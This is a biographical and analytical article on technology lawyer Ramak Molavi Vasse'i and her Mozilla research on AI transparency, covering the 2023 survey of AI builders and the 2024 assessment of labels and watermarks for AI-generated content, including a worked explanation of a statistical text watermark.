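# Ramak Molavi Vasse'i: technology lawyer and AI transparency researcher

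## Her career in law, digital rights and AI research

Ramak Molavi Vasse'i is a technology lawyer and digital rights advocate who studies AI transparency, which means telling people what an AI system is for, what data went into it, what its limits and effects are, and who is responsible for it. From September 2021 to April 2024 she led the Meaningful AI Transparency project at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser. She and Jesse McCrosky wrote the project's first report, *AI Transparency in Practice* (2023), a survey and interview study of people who build AI systems. She and Gabriel Udoh wrote the second, *In Transparency We Trust?* (2024), a desk study of labels and watermarks for AI-generated content. Some sources, including Mozilla's own staff list, shorten her name to Ramak Molavi.

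### Law and digital rights

The fullest account of her career is on her own website, The Law Technologist. In a copy from July 2024, she describes herself as a digital rights advocate and independent AI researcher. Digital rights are civil rights, such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment, as they apply online and to automated systems. She lists her subjects as AI ethics and governance, privacy and data protection, and the regulation of emerging technologies, and says she wants technology to be sustainable and to serve the public good.

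In the biography she published in English and German, she calls herself a "digital rights advocate" in the English version and an *Anwältin für digitale Rechte* in the German. *Anwältin* usually means a woman who practises law, but it can also mean a woman who takes up a cause, so the phrase does not establish whether she has represented clients. She names no degree, bar admission, employer before Mozilla or reason for turning to AI, and neither Mozilla's profile of her nor its festival programme gives these details.

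Her legal background is easier to see in her research. Participants in the 2023 study gave "lack of regulation" as one reason transparency had not been widely adopted. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky called this a paradox, because data protection, copyright, competition and anti-discrimination law already applied to AI. They attributed the problem to weak enforcement of those laws, a lack of harmonised standards and little outside pressure.

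### At Mozilla

At the Mozilla Foundation, she worked in Mozilla Insights, a small research group that studied what Mozilla calls trustworthy AI and developed recommendations on it, with a focus on transparency, data governance and equity. Mozilla named eight people in a staff list from the spring of 2024. Kasia Odrozek led the team, and Molavi Vasse'i was listed under research with Stefan Baack, and Max Gahntz under policy research. The rest were editors, a project manager and an engagement specialist. In February 2023, her colleagues published a legal guide for builders experimenting with data governance. A year later, they published a study of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages on which many developers train language models. They found that the archive had improved transparency and competition in generative AI but had also contributed to biased and opaque models.

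Mozilla listed her as Senior Researcher, while Thoughtworks, the technology consultancy that took part in the 2023 study, called her Mozilla's AI transparency research lead. Both titles appear to refer to the same job, with the first giving her rank in the team and the second describing the project she ran.

In her biography she also mentions being named one of the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" for 2023. The initiative Women in AI Ethics has published the list since 2018. A selection committee chooses the names, and the organisers say they do not rank them and look for "hidden figures and unknown voices" more than influencers. For the 2025 round, they asked that candidates work mainly on AI ethics and promote both responsible AI and diversity, and they gave priority to people from groups underrepresented in the field. Women in AI Ethics announced the 2023 list on 12 December 2022, three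 months before her first Mozilla report was published.

She led and conducted the research for that report, including the survey and interviews. McCrosky, a data scientist at Thoughtworks, joined as co-author and contributed to the practical advice, drawing on his own desk research and industry experience. He had worked with data and statistics since 2009, at organisations including Mozilla, Google and Statistics Canada, and was Thoughtworks' head of sustainability and social change for Finland when the report was published. She and McCrosky thank Odrozek and Ashley Boyd in the acknowledgements for informing the direction of Mozilla's transparency research, and Bogdana Rakova for supporting the project from the design stage onwards.

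The report is dated 15 March 2023, though Mozilla lists it under 20 March. The launch event was *AI Transparency in Practice demystified! Ask us Anything!* (2023), an open question session at MozFest, Mozilla's annual festival. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky answered questions, and the AI ethics researcher Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who had commented on the report, hosted. Molavi Vasse'i also shared the main results with the European AI Alliance, the European Commission's forum for discussing AI policy. Her post there had the same title as the report, *AI Transparency in Practice*, and in it she invited readers to contact her about further research.

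### Transparency and explainability

Much of her work at Mozilla depends on distinguishing "transparency" from "explainability", terms that people often use interchangeably. Explainability refers to methods that try to show why an AI system produced a given output. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky treat it as one part of transparency. They cite an earlier example of the distinction from 2020, when the European Parliament made recommendations that asked for explainability in addition to transparency.

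In one of their examples, a personnel officer uses a recommender system to find the top five candidates among hundreds of CVs. An explainability tool might show which features of a CV lowered a candidate's ranking. The candidate would still not know what data the developers had used, what the system was meant to predict, who in the company is responsible for the result or how to object to it. Transparency in the wider sense includes all of this, and most of it requires no special software. A company can name a responsible person or send a letter after a decision without examining how the model works internally.

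The two authors emphasise the metric, the quantity that developers set a system to maximise or predict. They describe a price-setting system that its vendors might advertise as finding prices that reflect the market, when it in fact maximises profits for property owners. A fully accurate explanation of a single price could still mislead a tenant about the system's purpose. They draw on the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who argued in 2018 that people can understand a system through its design goals, how its makers built and optimised it, and its results in a particular setting. On this view, a model's complexity does not justify secrecy, because its makers can disclose what they designed it to do even where nobody can trace each calculation.

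When someone needs to trace the calculation, a developer has two options. One is to build a model too complex for a person to read, often called a black box, and then use a second tool to explain its results. The other is to choose an interpretable model, one simple enough for a human expert to inspect directly. The standard example is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions. An expert can follow the branches to see how it reached a result. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky prefer interpretable models wherever traceability is required, because they consider the available explanation tools inadequate.

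The word "meaningful" in the project's name adds a further condition. In her use, information is meaningful when a particular group can understand it and act on it, for example to contest a decision, opt out, judge whether the system is fair or find out who is responsible, so no single document will suit everyone. The 2023 report lists seven groups, from builders to regulators, and distinguishes the end user of a product from the person subject to its decisions. Someone who posts videos on Instagram is an end user, while a delivery driver whose pay depends on an algorithm is a subject and may never have chosen to deal with the system. Some information may suit neither of them. Car buyers leave safety testing to standards bodies and regulators, and the report suggests that some facts about AI systems should likewise go to a third party with the skill to use them.

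More disclosure can also do harm. Too much leads to what the authors call transparency fatigue, a mixture of exhaustion and cynicism, and badly designed disclosure can give people a false sense of control. They use "transparency washing" for incomplete or misleading information that an organisation releases just to meet a demand. Mozilla quoted Molavi Vasse'i as saying, "Transparency is not a goal, but a means to achieving trustworthy AI".

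If transparency is a means, publishing information is not enough to show success, and a researcher also has to ask whether anyone could use it. The definition is also very wide. It covers a system's environmental effects and social setting as well as its data and code, so a company could do well on one part and badly on the rest. Calling a system "more transparent" is therefore vague unless someone specifies which information is meant and for whom.

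### From builders' practice to the labelling of AI content

Most of the 2023 report concerns systems that make or support decisions about people. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, did not fit that pattern well. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky noted that a general-purpose system has no fixed purpose to disclose, which makes it harder to know what to ask about it. Often one organisation builds the model and another puts it into a product, and they expected the second organisation to have a more definite purpose for it. They also pointed out that such systems can write text that passes for human work, so readers need to know how far people and machines were each involved in producing it. This kind of transparency differs from explaining a decision, because someone reading an article or watching a video may have no dealings with the AI system but still needs to know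 where the content came from.

At the end of the report they announced that the project would move in this direction. The next stage was to examine two provisions of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed on 21 April 2021 and which was then still a draft. The law sorts AI systems largely by risk and places the heaviest duties on those who make and use high-risk ones, such as systems for hiring or for access to public benefits. Article 13 of the draft required providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 52, which became Article 50 in the final text adopted in 2024, covered disclosure to the public, including the duty to declare that certain content is artificial. Molavi Vasse'i asked people who knew of existing labelling projects to write to her, and planned workshops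 on how to put transparency into practice.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, addresses the same problem by regulating online platforms and other intermediaries. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks that their services create, for instance to elections or fundamental rights, take steps to reduce them and submit to independent audits. Synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or heavily altered, mostly reaches people through such platforms. The AI Act's disclosure rules apply to those who provide or use the AI system, while the Digital Services Act applies to the services that distribute the content. Mozilla already had an interest in opening up platforms and had investigated YouTube's recommendations in a project called YouTube Regrets. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky cited that experience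 as evidence of how hard it is for outsiders to get information about a recommender system.

The turn towards legislation also fits their experience that organisations met legal demands for transparency only once a law had come into force. They gave the example of Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which required large social networks to handle complaints about illegal posts and to report on how they did so. If that is right, a study of voluntary practice in 2023 could show how little organisations did without pressure, and the next useful question was whether the duties legislators were drafting would work.

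Mozilla published *In Transparency We Trust?* on 26 February 2024. The report addresses that question for labels and watermarks and covers the Article 52 half of the plan. Her Mozilla profile listed only the two reports and no separate publication on Article 13.

### After Mozilla

Her work on the project ended in April 2024, two months after the second report. By July she was describing herself on The Law Technologist as an independent researcher, a visiting lecturer at the University of Potsdam and an AI governance adviser working under the name Human in Command. She does not say when the teaching or advisory work began, so she may have started either while at Mozilla. No later account of her roles was found, and her position in 2025 and 2026 is unclear.

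## The 2023 survey of people who build AI systems

In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky use their definition of meaningful transparency to ask whether the people receiving any disclosure can understand it and whether it serves the purpose they wanted it for.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on a scoring model's output. A list of the model's 200 input variables wouldn't help the applicant, because few people could understand it. A short letter citing, for example, the number of loans they had applied for in the past year could be clear but still not help them contest the decision. To do that, they need to know what data the bank held about them, so they can correct mistakes, and who will hear an appeal. Other applicants will want to know what they could change to get approved, which Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky give as a typical question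 from users. Even a correct answer may soon be out of date, because financial firms may retrain their models every hour, as one survey participant pointed out.

To decide whether to follow the model's advice, the loan officer needs to know whose data the developers used to train it and where it performs badly, since a model trained on people in one region may not work in another. If the bank bought the model from another company, it also needs to know whether the model is safe to use for something else, such as mortgages.

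A regulator has to look at all the applicants together. The bank may have left ethnicity out of the model but included home address, which can reveal both ethnicity and wealth. Nobody could detect this from a single refusal letter. The regulator would need the training data, the metric and the refusal rates for different groups, which would overwhelm most applicants.

Sending that file to everyone could also shift responsibility onto them. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky compare this to online privacy, where companies publish long policies, design misleading consent forms and leave users to protect themselves. A bank could likewise argue that anyone who received the file and did not object had accepted the decision. One builder in the survey doubted that people affected by AI could ever use such information, writing that they might manage it for one system but not when every service sends it.

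Greater trust is not a sign of success either. The two authors cite research in which people came to trust an AI system simply because they had received a lot of information about it. In other research they cite, effective transparency made users more likely to question the system's recommendations.

### Who took part

The researchers ran an anonymous survey of 52 people and interviewed seven others, all with experience of AI transparency. The survey respondents were 5 developers, 9 software engineers, 9 machine-learning engineers, 9 data scientists and 20 people in other roles, such as product managers and internal auditors. Most built systems for government, public services, health care or finance. The researchers found people through LinkedIn, Twitter, GitHub and Slack, asked AI ethics groups for names, and contacted start-ups that sell transparency services.

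Recruitment began at least a year before publication. Molavi Vasse'i posted a call for participants, *Mozilla research survey on AI Transparency Best Practices*, on the European AI Alliance's forum in February 2022, so many of the answers probably predate ChatGPT. She asked for people with experience of transparency tools and techniques, whom she called "a niche audience" in a comment.

She told readers that the survey would take about 15 minutes. The published study had 48 questions, which would leave less than 20 seconds for each, and some required participants to rank a long list of options or write an answer. Only 19 people finished. The early question about motives received 48 answers, while the questions near the end about how builders should provide transparency received between 4 and 19.

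Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky report 55 answers to a question about data sources, three more than the number of survey participants. They do not explain the difference, but they may have included some of the interviewees or removed a few participants later. Thoughtworks' *Mozilla Study Reveals AI Transparency is Rarely Prioritized Among Tech Builders* lists seven countries, counting England and Scotland separately, but only nine participants had given a location, so the geographical spread is less certain than the list suggests.

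The sample is small for this field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The surveys among them averaged 201 participants, though the sizes varied enormously, and the interview studies averaged 27. In their methodology annex, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky call their work exploratory and say that it cannot represent builders in general. Its percentages are best read as describing only the people who answered. The open answers and interviews are more useful, because one builder's account can show that a problem exists, though not how common it is.

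### Why builders worked on transparency

The 48 people who ranked 12 possible motives for working on transparency put accuracy first. They mainly wanted to debug their models and improve the results, and legal compliance and audits were among their weakest motives. Mozilla (2023) stated in its press release that over 90% of respondents had ranked ethical guidelines 11th out of 12. Such close agreement on 11th place would be surprising. The press office may have confused the share who gave that ranking with the share who answered the question, which was 92% (48 of 52 respondents).

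Of the 52 builders, 31 had a veto over AI decisions and 21 could only advise. One builder described managers who put business first and would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Staff could discuss ethics, the builder said, but the discussion could not lead to a decision that cost the company money.

The answers about impact assessments suggest that law mattered more than the ranking implies. Fourteen of 16 respondents said their organisations assessed the privacy implications of their AI models. About 7 of 15 said theirs had internally discussed or assessed the effects on individuals and society, and 5 of 15 said theirs assessed environmental effects. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky attribute the high figure for privacy to detailed data protection rules. A builder may see transparency as a way to find bugs while their company assesses privacy because the law requires it, so a ranking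 of personal motives is weak evidence of why an organisation acts.

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), an interview study on data quality in machine learning, found nearly the opposite in a different group. Most participants gave audits, legal obligations and fear of fines as reasons for their work. To take part, they had to have dealt with compliance before. Many treated the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, as routine, but fewer were familiar with the newer AI Act.

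Deng and colleagues found that staff often cite current or expected regulation to persuade their companies to invest in responsible AI. Studies since 2023 also more often describe explainability as planned work, with set goals and internal audits, whereas earlier studies found individuals improvising. But more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies put such work behind other AI development, which supports the Mozilla study's finding that it has low priority. The Mozilla study's low ranking of legal compliance as a motive seems to be more a result of its date and sample. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky expected that motive to grow as new EU laws took effect.

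### Whether the metric matched the goal

Of the 24 builders who answered the question, 92% said they understood the metric their system was optimising. When asked whether that metric matched the system's stated goal, 68% of 25 respondents said yes. The other eight (32%) saw a difference or doubted that the metric was appropriate. One said the system could reach its best score without producing the best outcome for the user. Another said the metric did not account for vulnerable groups.

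Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky use online advertising to show how this can happen. A developer assumes that people click on adverts they find useful and sets the system to maximise clicks. Misleading adverts also attract clicks, and are often easier to make than useful ones, so the system spreads them more widely. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

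In Mozilla's press release, McCrosky said that the builders' doubts help explain why AI systems discriminate and amplify misinformation. Eight people's doubts about their own systems cannot support such a broad claim. But they do show why disclosing the metric matters, since even the people who built these systems were unsure that the stated purpose was the real one. Builders rarely shared information about metrics or system design, apart from details of bias in their data.

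### Who received the information

Most of the information went to clients and colleagues. The 26 people who described what they gave clients and expert users mentioned reports on past decisions, breakdowns of a decision by factor, and descriptions of the data. The researchers received one answer about people affected by the decisions, which was that such a person generally cannot debug the system. None of the 26 described a way to inform regulators or watchdogs such as journalists and campaign groups, and nobody was working on transparency for the general public.

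A company may inform regulators even if a respondent left the answer empty, because a data scientist may not know what the legal department sends. But the bias in the sample strengthens this finding, since the respondents already worked on transparency, most of them for 20% to 50% of their time. If they were not reaching the public, builders with no interest in the subject were unlikely to be doing so.

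Builders' advice also differed from their practice. They often used model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, data and limits, but 16 respondents ranked them last among the options for clients and expert users. They ranked dashboards highly, though none of their organisations offered one. Half of the participants skipped a question about how, and how much, to inform different groups, and one interviewee called it a "million dollar question".

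One builder saw no public demand for transparency. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the general public prioritized transparency more than AI practitioners did. In other studies they reviewed, explainability work won support inside companies once customers asked for it. The builder may have seen no demand partly because the public has no easy way to reach the people who build these systems.

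Developers of newer systems describe a similar order of priorities. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company building systems in which several language models work together. Some thought it too early to offer users much transparency and wanted it first for debugging. One said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. Another described the dilemma in the title, in which long-term trust requires transparency but customers first want proof that the system works. The sample is again small, but the habit of treating transparency as a debugging aid is not limited to the older systems in the Mozilla study.

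### Explanation tools and interpretable models

Of the 19 people who answered a question about trust in explanation tools, none fully trusted the results. Twelve (63%) distrusted them, and the other seven were sceptical or unsure. Even if these 19 had been a random sample, the true share who distrusted the results could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

LIME, one of the best-known explanation tools, uses a second model to explain a decision after it is made, which is called a post hoc explanation. To explain a refused loan, it makes many slightly altered copies of the application, with changes such as a higher income or fewer debts, and records how the original model scores each. It then fits a simple model to those scores and reports which factors mattered most in the simple model. Because the simple model only approximates the original, it loses information and can be wrong.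 Survey participants had seen misleading explanations, and interviewees said that users often misread explanations. Experts in fields such as medicine did not always admit that they were confused, so developers did not learn of the problem.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got more favourable answers from 34 users of post hoc tools, most of them academics. Twenty-six said the tools had helped them significantly or moderately, though 15 said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Only three named regulatory compliance as a goal. The researchers warn that people who liked the tools may have been more willing to take part.

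The two surveys asked different questions, so both results can be true. A developer can use a rough explanation to look for a bug and then test whether the bug is real. A loan applicant usually can't test the explanation and, if it is wrong, may base an appeal on a factor that didn't affect the decision. Distrust may also be a sign of experience. Deng and colleagues describe repeated cases of practitioners trusting interpretability tools too much because they did not fully understand the output.

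An interpretable model doesn't need a second model, which could be wrong about the calculation, to explain it. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky recommend interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who found a very simple model about as accurate as COMPAS, a complex commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending. The two authors accept that a complex model sometimes performs better, but argue that the difference is smaller and less common than many people assume. Some of their interviewees also recommended simple linear models, which add up weighted factors, because they are often good enough.

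A simple model is readable only if its inputs also have a plain meaning, such as the number of recent loan applications. A developer who combines them into abstract scores loses the benefit. A readable model can still be unfair if it relies on home address, although an expert would be more likely to notice. The authors mean that experts, not the general public, can interpret these models, so applicants would still need a letter in ordinary language.

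The advice also has a technical limit. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, agree that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, but say there is no known way to make large language models interpretable. The advice therefore suits a bank that scores loans from a table of financial data much better than one that asks a chatbot to assess applications.

### Fraud and trade secrets

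Some builders thought more transparency could do harm. One worried it would help people write malware that evades detection. Another, who worked on fraud detection, said that explaining why the system had blocked someone would also tell fraudsters how it caught them. Others feared losing trade secrets.

In response to the concern about trade secrets, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky say that transparency means explaining and describing algorithms and data, not publishing them. That works reasonably well for the loan, because the bank can keep its model from competitors and still tell an applicant that too many recent applications counted against them.

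It is a weaker answer on fraud, where even a general description may help someone avoid detection. Their suggestion of leaving complex information to a third party would work better here, because a regulator could check a fraud detection system without making sensitive details public. Someone the system had wrongly accused would still need to know what the accusation was and where to appeal.

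## The 2024 assessment of labels and watermarks for AI-generated content

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) asked in *In Transparency We Trust?* whether the available techniques for disclosing synthetic content would reduce the harm it causes. Lawmakers in the EU, the United States and China were already proposing or adopting disclosure duties. The paper's ratings are informed opinion, based on a review of published work on labels and watermarks and of the laws that call for them, with no new experiment or survey. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh warned that data were scarce because the field was moving so fast.

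### From raw to fully synthetic content

The two authors place content on a scale by how much it has been processed, and compare it to food. Raw content includes a hand drawing, a photo straight from the camera or a text someone typed. Minimally edited content includes a text corrected with a grammar checker or a photo with adjusted contrast. "Ultra-processed" content includes a photo in which someone has replaced a face or a text with whole paragraphs rewritten by a paraphrasing tool. Fully synthetic content, at the far end of the scale, is generated by an AI system from the start.

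They are concerned with ultra-processed and fully synthetic content made with AI, mainly where people expect facts. An obviously artificial scene in a film or game is usually harmless, so where content falls on the scale does not by itself make it deceptive.

They warn that fake images and videos can reduce trust in the news in general or interfere with elections, as with a video in which Zambia's president appeared to say he would not seek re-election. Cloned voices and personalised phishing emails help fraudsters. Sexual deepfakes degrade the people they depict, and a security company found that 96% of the deepfakes online in 2019 were pornographic. They also list emotional attachment to chatbots, unfair competition for artists, and model collapse, in which a model's output degrades because its developers trained it on other models' output.

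Disclosure would help with some of these problems much more than others. A voter who learns that a video is artificial can disregard it, and a developer who can detect synthetic text can leave it out of the training data. But a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake, and most people who grow attached to a companion chatbot already know it is software.

### Labels that people can see or hear

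Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh divide disclosure methods by who or what can read them. They count a visible logo on an image as a label because a person can see it, though many people would call it a watermark.

Visual labels are words or icons placed on the content. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, adopted an icon. A good icon costs little and is quick to understand, but anyone with simple editing software can remove it, and it may cover part of the picture. Someone can also falsely label a human artist's work as AI-generated. The wording of a label affects how people interpret it. In a five-country study cited in the assessment, people associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it.

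An audio label is a spoken notice or recognisable sound, such as a voice that says "I am a chatbot" at the start of a phone call. It suits conversations with machines that sound human. In a recording, it interrupts the content, and a listener who joins late may miss it or mistake it for part of the programme. Deaf people cannot hear it, just as blind people cannot see a visual label.

Descriptions and disclaimers are longer written notices, such as a caption, a byline or a screen before a video. They have room to include the source of the material or whether the people in it consented, but they can overwhelm readers. They are also easy to separate from the content. Someone who downloads a video may leave the caption behind, and a viewer may react to the video before reaching a notice at the end.

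### Marks that software reads

The simplest machine-readable disclosure is metadata, the information stored in a file alongside the image or sound. It can record the author, the time, the editing history and whether AI was involved. Any program that supports the format can read it, and adding it does not change the image or sound. However, many platforms strip metadata from files when people upload them, and users can edit or delete it.

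Software embeds a frequency watermark in the content itself by separating an image or recording into components, from slow, broad changes to fine detail, and slightly altering some of them. A detector looks for the pattern in those components. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh say that designers often choose the low frequencies because they are less sensitive to attack. If designers do this carelessly, people may notice the change, and someone can still damage the mark by manipulating the file.

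A cryptographic watermark hides information that a detector can find or verify only with a secret key. The authors consider this method strong for images, audio and video, though someone has to store and distribute the keys safely. They consider it weak for text, because the mark is often in formatting or metadata that copying and pasting removes.

Statistical watermarks change the pattern of many small choices, such as pixel values or the words in a text, and a detector tests whether the pattern is too regular to be chance. They are hard to remove without lowering the content's quality, but heavy alteration can defeat them. Like all machine-readable methods, they are invisible to viewers.

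The last two categories overlap more than the taxonomy suggests. The assessment's example of a statistical watermark uses a cryptographic key, and it survives copying and pasting because its signal is in the words. One of its cryptographic examples, Meta's AudioSeal, relies on two neural networks trained together. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes how one network adds a faint sound to a recording while the other learns to find it.

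### How a text watermark works in numbers

The statistical watermark in the report comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who designed it while on leave at OpenAI. He described it in a 2022 talk, and the report cites the transcript, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He gave the exact rule in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP.

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method changes only the source of the randomness and keeps the probabilities the same.

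Suppose a model has written "The train was late and the platform was" and gives "crowded" and "busy" a 50% chance each of coming next. A secret function gives each candidate a number *r* between 0 and 1, based on a key and the few tokens before it. Say "crowded" gets 0.9 and "busy" gets 0.3. The software picks the candidate with the highest value of *r* to the power of 1/*p*, where *p* is the candidate's probability. Here 1/*p* is 2, so the values are 0.81 and 0.09, and the software picks "crowded". Other preceding words would produce different numbers, and "busy" would win half the time.

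The power preserves the model's probabilities. If "crowded" had a probability of only 25%, the software would raise its *r* to the fourth power, so it would need a much higher *r* to be chosen. Aaronson says one can prove that each token still comes up exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify, as far as anyone without the key can tell.

To check a text, someone with the key recalculates *r* for each token and adds up the natural logarithm of 1/(1 − *r*). They don't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. "Crowded" adds 2.30 to the score, while "busy" would have added 0.36. Text written without the key scores 1 per token on average. If every token is a choice between two equally likely words, watermarked text averages 1.5, because the software always takes the higher of two numbers. The table applies Aaronson's formula to texts of different lengths.

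| Number of such choices | Average score, no watermark | Average score, watermarked | Standard deviation, no watermark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 10 |
| 400 | 400 | 600 | 20 |

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average. With 20 choices, about one unmarked text in 50 would reach 30 by chance, which is too high an error rate to justify accusing a student. With 100 choices, fewer than one in 100,000 would reach 150.

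Text is hard to watermark when the model has almost no choice about the next token, as when it lists prime numbers. The amount of text a checker needs grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, a measure of how much choice the model has, so halving the entropy means the checker needs about four times as much text. Aaronson said that in tests of a prototype, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. Changing a few words damages only the short runs of tokens that contain them, and the rest still count towards the score, but a complete paraphrase by another AI system can remove the watermark.

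### The Fitness Check

To judge the methods, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh started from six criteria that the OECD uses to evaluate public policies: relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. They concentrated on effectiveness (whether a method would reduce the harms on their list) and, to a lesser extent, sustainability (whether the benefit would last), so a technically sound method can still get a poor rating. They call the Fitness Check "a purely subjective tool" and intend it to encourage a critical look at regulation.

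They rated human-facing disclosure Low. Labels work only if people notice, understand and care about them, and people who want to deceive will leave them off or remove them. A label may also come too late to help the victim of a sexual deepfake. The authors expected labelling rules to become outdated quickly and to be expensive to enforce. They also worried that labels would increase distrust of the media, give users more information to deal with and leave them to protect themselves.

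The assessment rated machine-readable disclosure Fair. Such disclosure is harder to tamper with and can be effective if companies add it when they create or distribute content. The assessment did not rate it higher because it depends on reliable, unbiased detectors, which were often missing. It also warned that an emphasis on watermarks could distract from other problems, such as targeted political advertising.

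Mozilla (2024) said in its press release that the researchers had evaluated seven methods and rated none "Good", but the report gives only two ratings, one for each group of methods. Metadata therefore gets the same "Fair" as a statistical watermark, although the researchers describe metadata as lacking tamper resistance. They discuss sustainability under its own heading for labels but not for watermarks, and they give no threshold between "Low" and "Fair", so another reader could accept all their evidence and reach different ratings.

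The authors question how long labelling would remain practical, citing a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 60% of the data used to develop AI and analytics would be synthetic by 2024. This is one of their weaker reasons, because the forecast concerns data for developers and gives little indication of how much synthetic content the public sees.

They also count dishonest users against labels, but such users can avoid watermarks too, by choosing an AI system that doesn't add them. The real advantage of a watermark is that the company running the system can add it without the user's cooperation. A platform could then detect the watermark and show a label automatically. The label would depend on the watermark, and the watermark would be of little use to viewers without the label, so separate ratings for the two are hard to interpret. They recommend combining labels and watermarks but do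 not rate the combination.

### Whether labels change belief or sharing

Studies published since then have tested some of the assumptions behind the Low rating. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with one of several labels or no label. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then said whether they believed the post's claim, for example that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest.

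In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. It lowered the intention to share by 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second experiment also found no clear effect on sharing. A label saying the image was manipulated lowered belief by 0.27 and also reduced the intention to share. The difference matters because many platforms' labels mention only AI. The researchers measured what people said they would do, and some participants said they had not noticed the label at first.

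The findings for text are less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of UK adults. Labels made people think a text about a policy was less accurate but had no significant effect on their support for the policy.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence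 interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or on the intention to share.

Of the people who were told who wrote the message, 92% believed the label, so they had not simply ignored it. The word "expert" may have offset any suspicion of AI. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. Readers have no obvious reason to reject a convincing, accurate argument because a machine wrote it, so this result is not evidence that labels fail when messages are false.

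The evidence on video fits the authors' concern about harm that a label cannot undo more closely. *Seeing is Believing*, an early version of a study by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, describes three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or moral transgression, some of them after seeing a warning. The main finding of the published version, *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, is that the videos still influenced people despite the warnings.

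These results broadly support a Low rating for labels meant to stop people from sharing or being influenced by synthetic content, but are more favourable to labels meant to tell people where content came from. Participants in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues rated the "AI-Generated" label 0.65 standard deviations higher than a "Misleading" label for helping them understand how an image was made. Knowing this is useful even if they share the image anyway, but it falls short of what Molavi Vasse'i means by meaningful transparency unless they can act on it.

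Wittenberg and colleagues warn that labelling only some content could lead people to take the absence of a label as a sign that an image is authentic. Their experiments did not test this, because each participant saw only one post.

### Whether detectors can find the watermarks

The Fair rating rests partly on a claim that is wrong as a general statement. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh write that "Current watermarking schemes are not designed for detection", citing the AudioSeal paper, in which San Roman and colleagues were discussing audio. Engineers had originally developed audio watermarks for purposes such as copyright protection, where they could assume that every recording they examined had one. They had therefore never trained their decoders on unmarked recordings, and the decoders were poor at detecting whether a recording had a watermark.

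AudioSeal was meant to solve this problem, and the report itself quotes Meta describing it as designed for detection. Aaronson's text watermark was also made for detection, since its score has no other purpose. The report summarises how his method picks tokens but leaves out the score, which may be why the contradiction went unnoticed.

The evidence about unreliable detectors has a similar problem. The assessment cites a tool that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 after it caught only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the tool would flag about 26 of those and 81 of the human essays, so most of its flags would be wrong. But the tool was a classifier, which guesses from the style of a text and does not look for a watermark. The assessment's evidence of bias against non-native English writers also comes from a study of such classifiers.

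San Roman and colleagues trained AudioSeal on 4,500 hours of speech and tested it on recordings altered in many ordinary ways, such as filtering, adding noise or changing the speed. They reported near-perfect detection, and AudioSeal could also locate synthetic speech within a longer recording. Listeners rated the quality of the watermarked audio at 77 points on average, compared with 80 for the originals. The developers ran these tests themselves, so the results are better evidence of how AudioSeal withstands everyday editing than of how it would withstand a determined attacker.

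Even a very good detector can produce many false alarms when used at scale. In an example from the same paper, a platform checks a billion recordings a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, which leaves its staff a million recordings to review each day.

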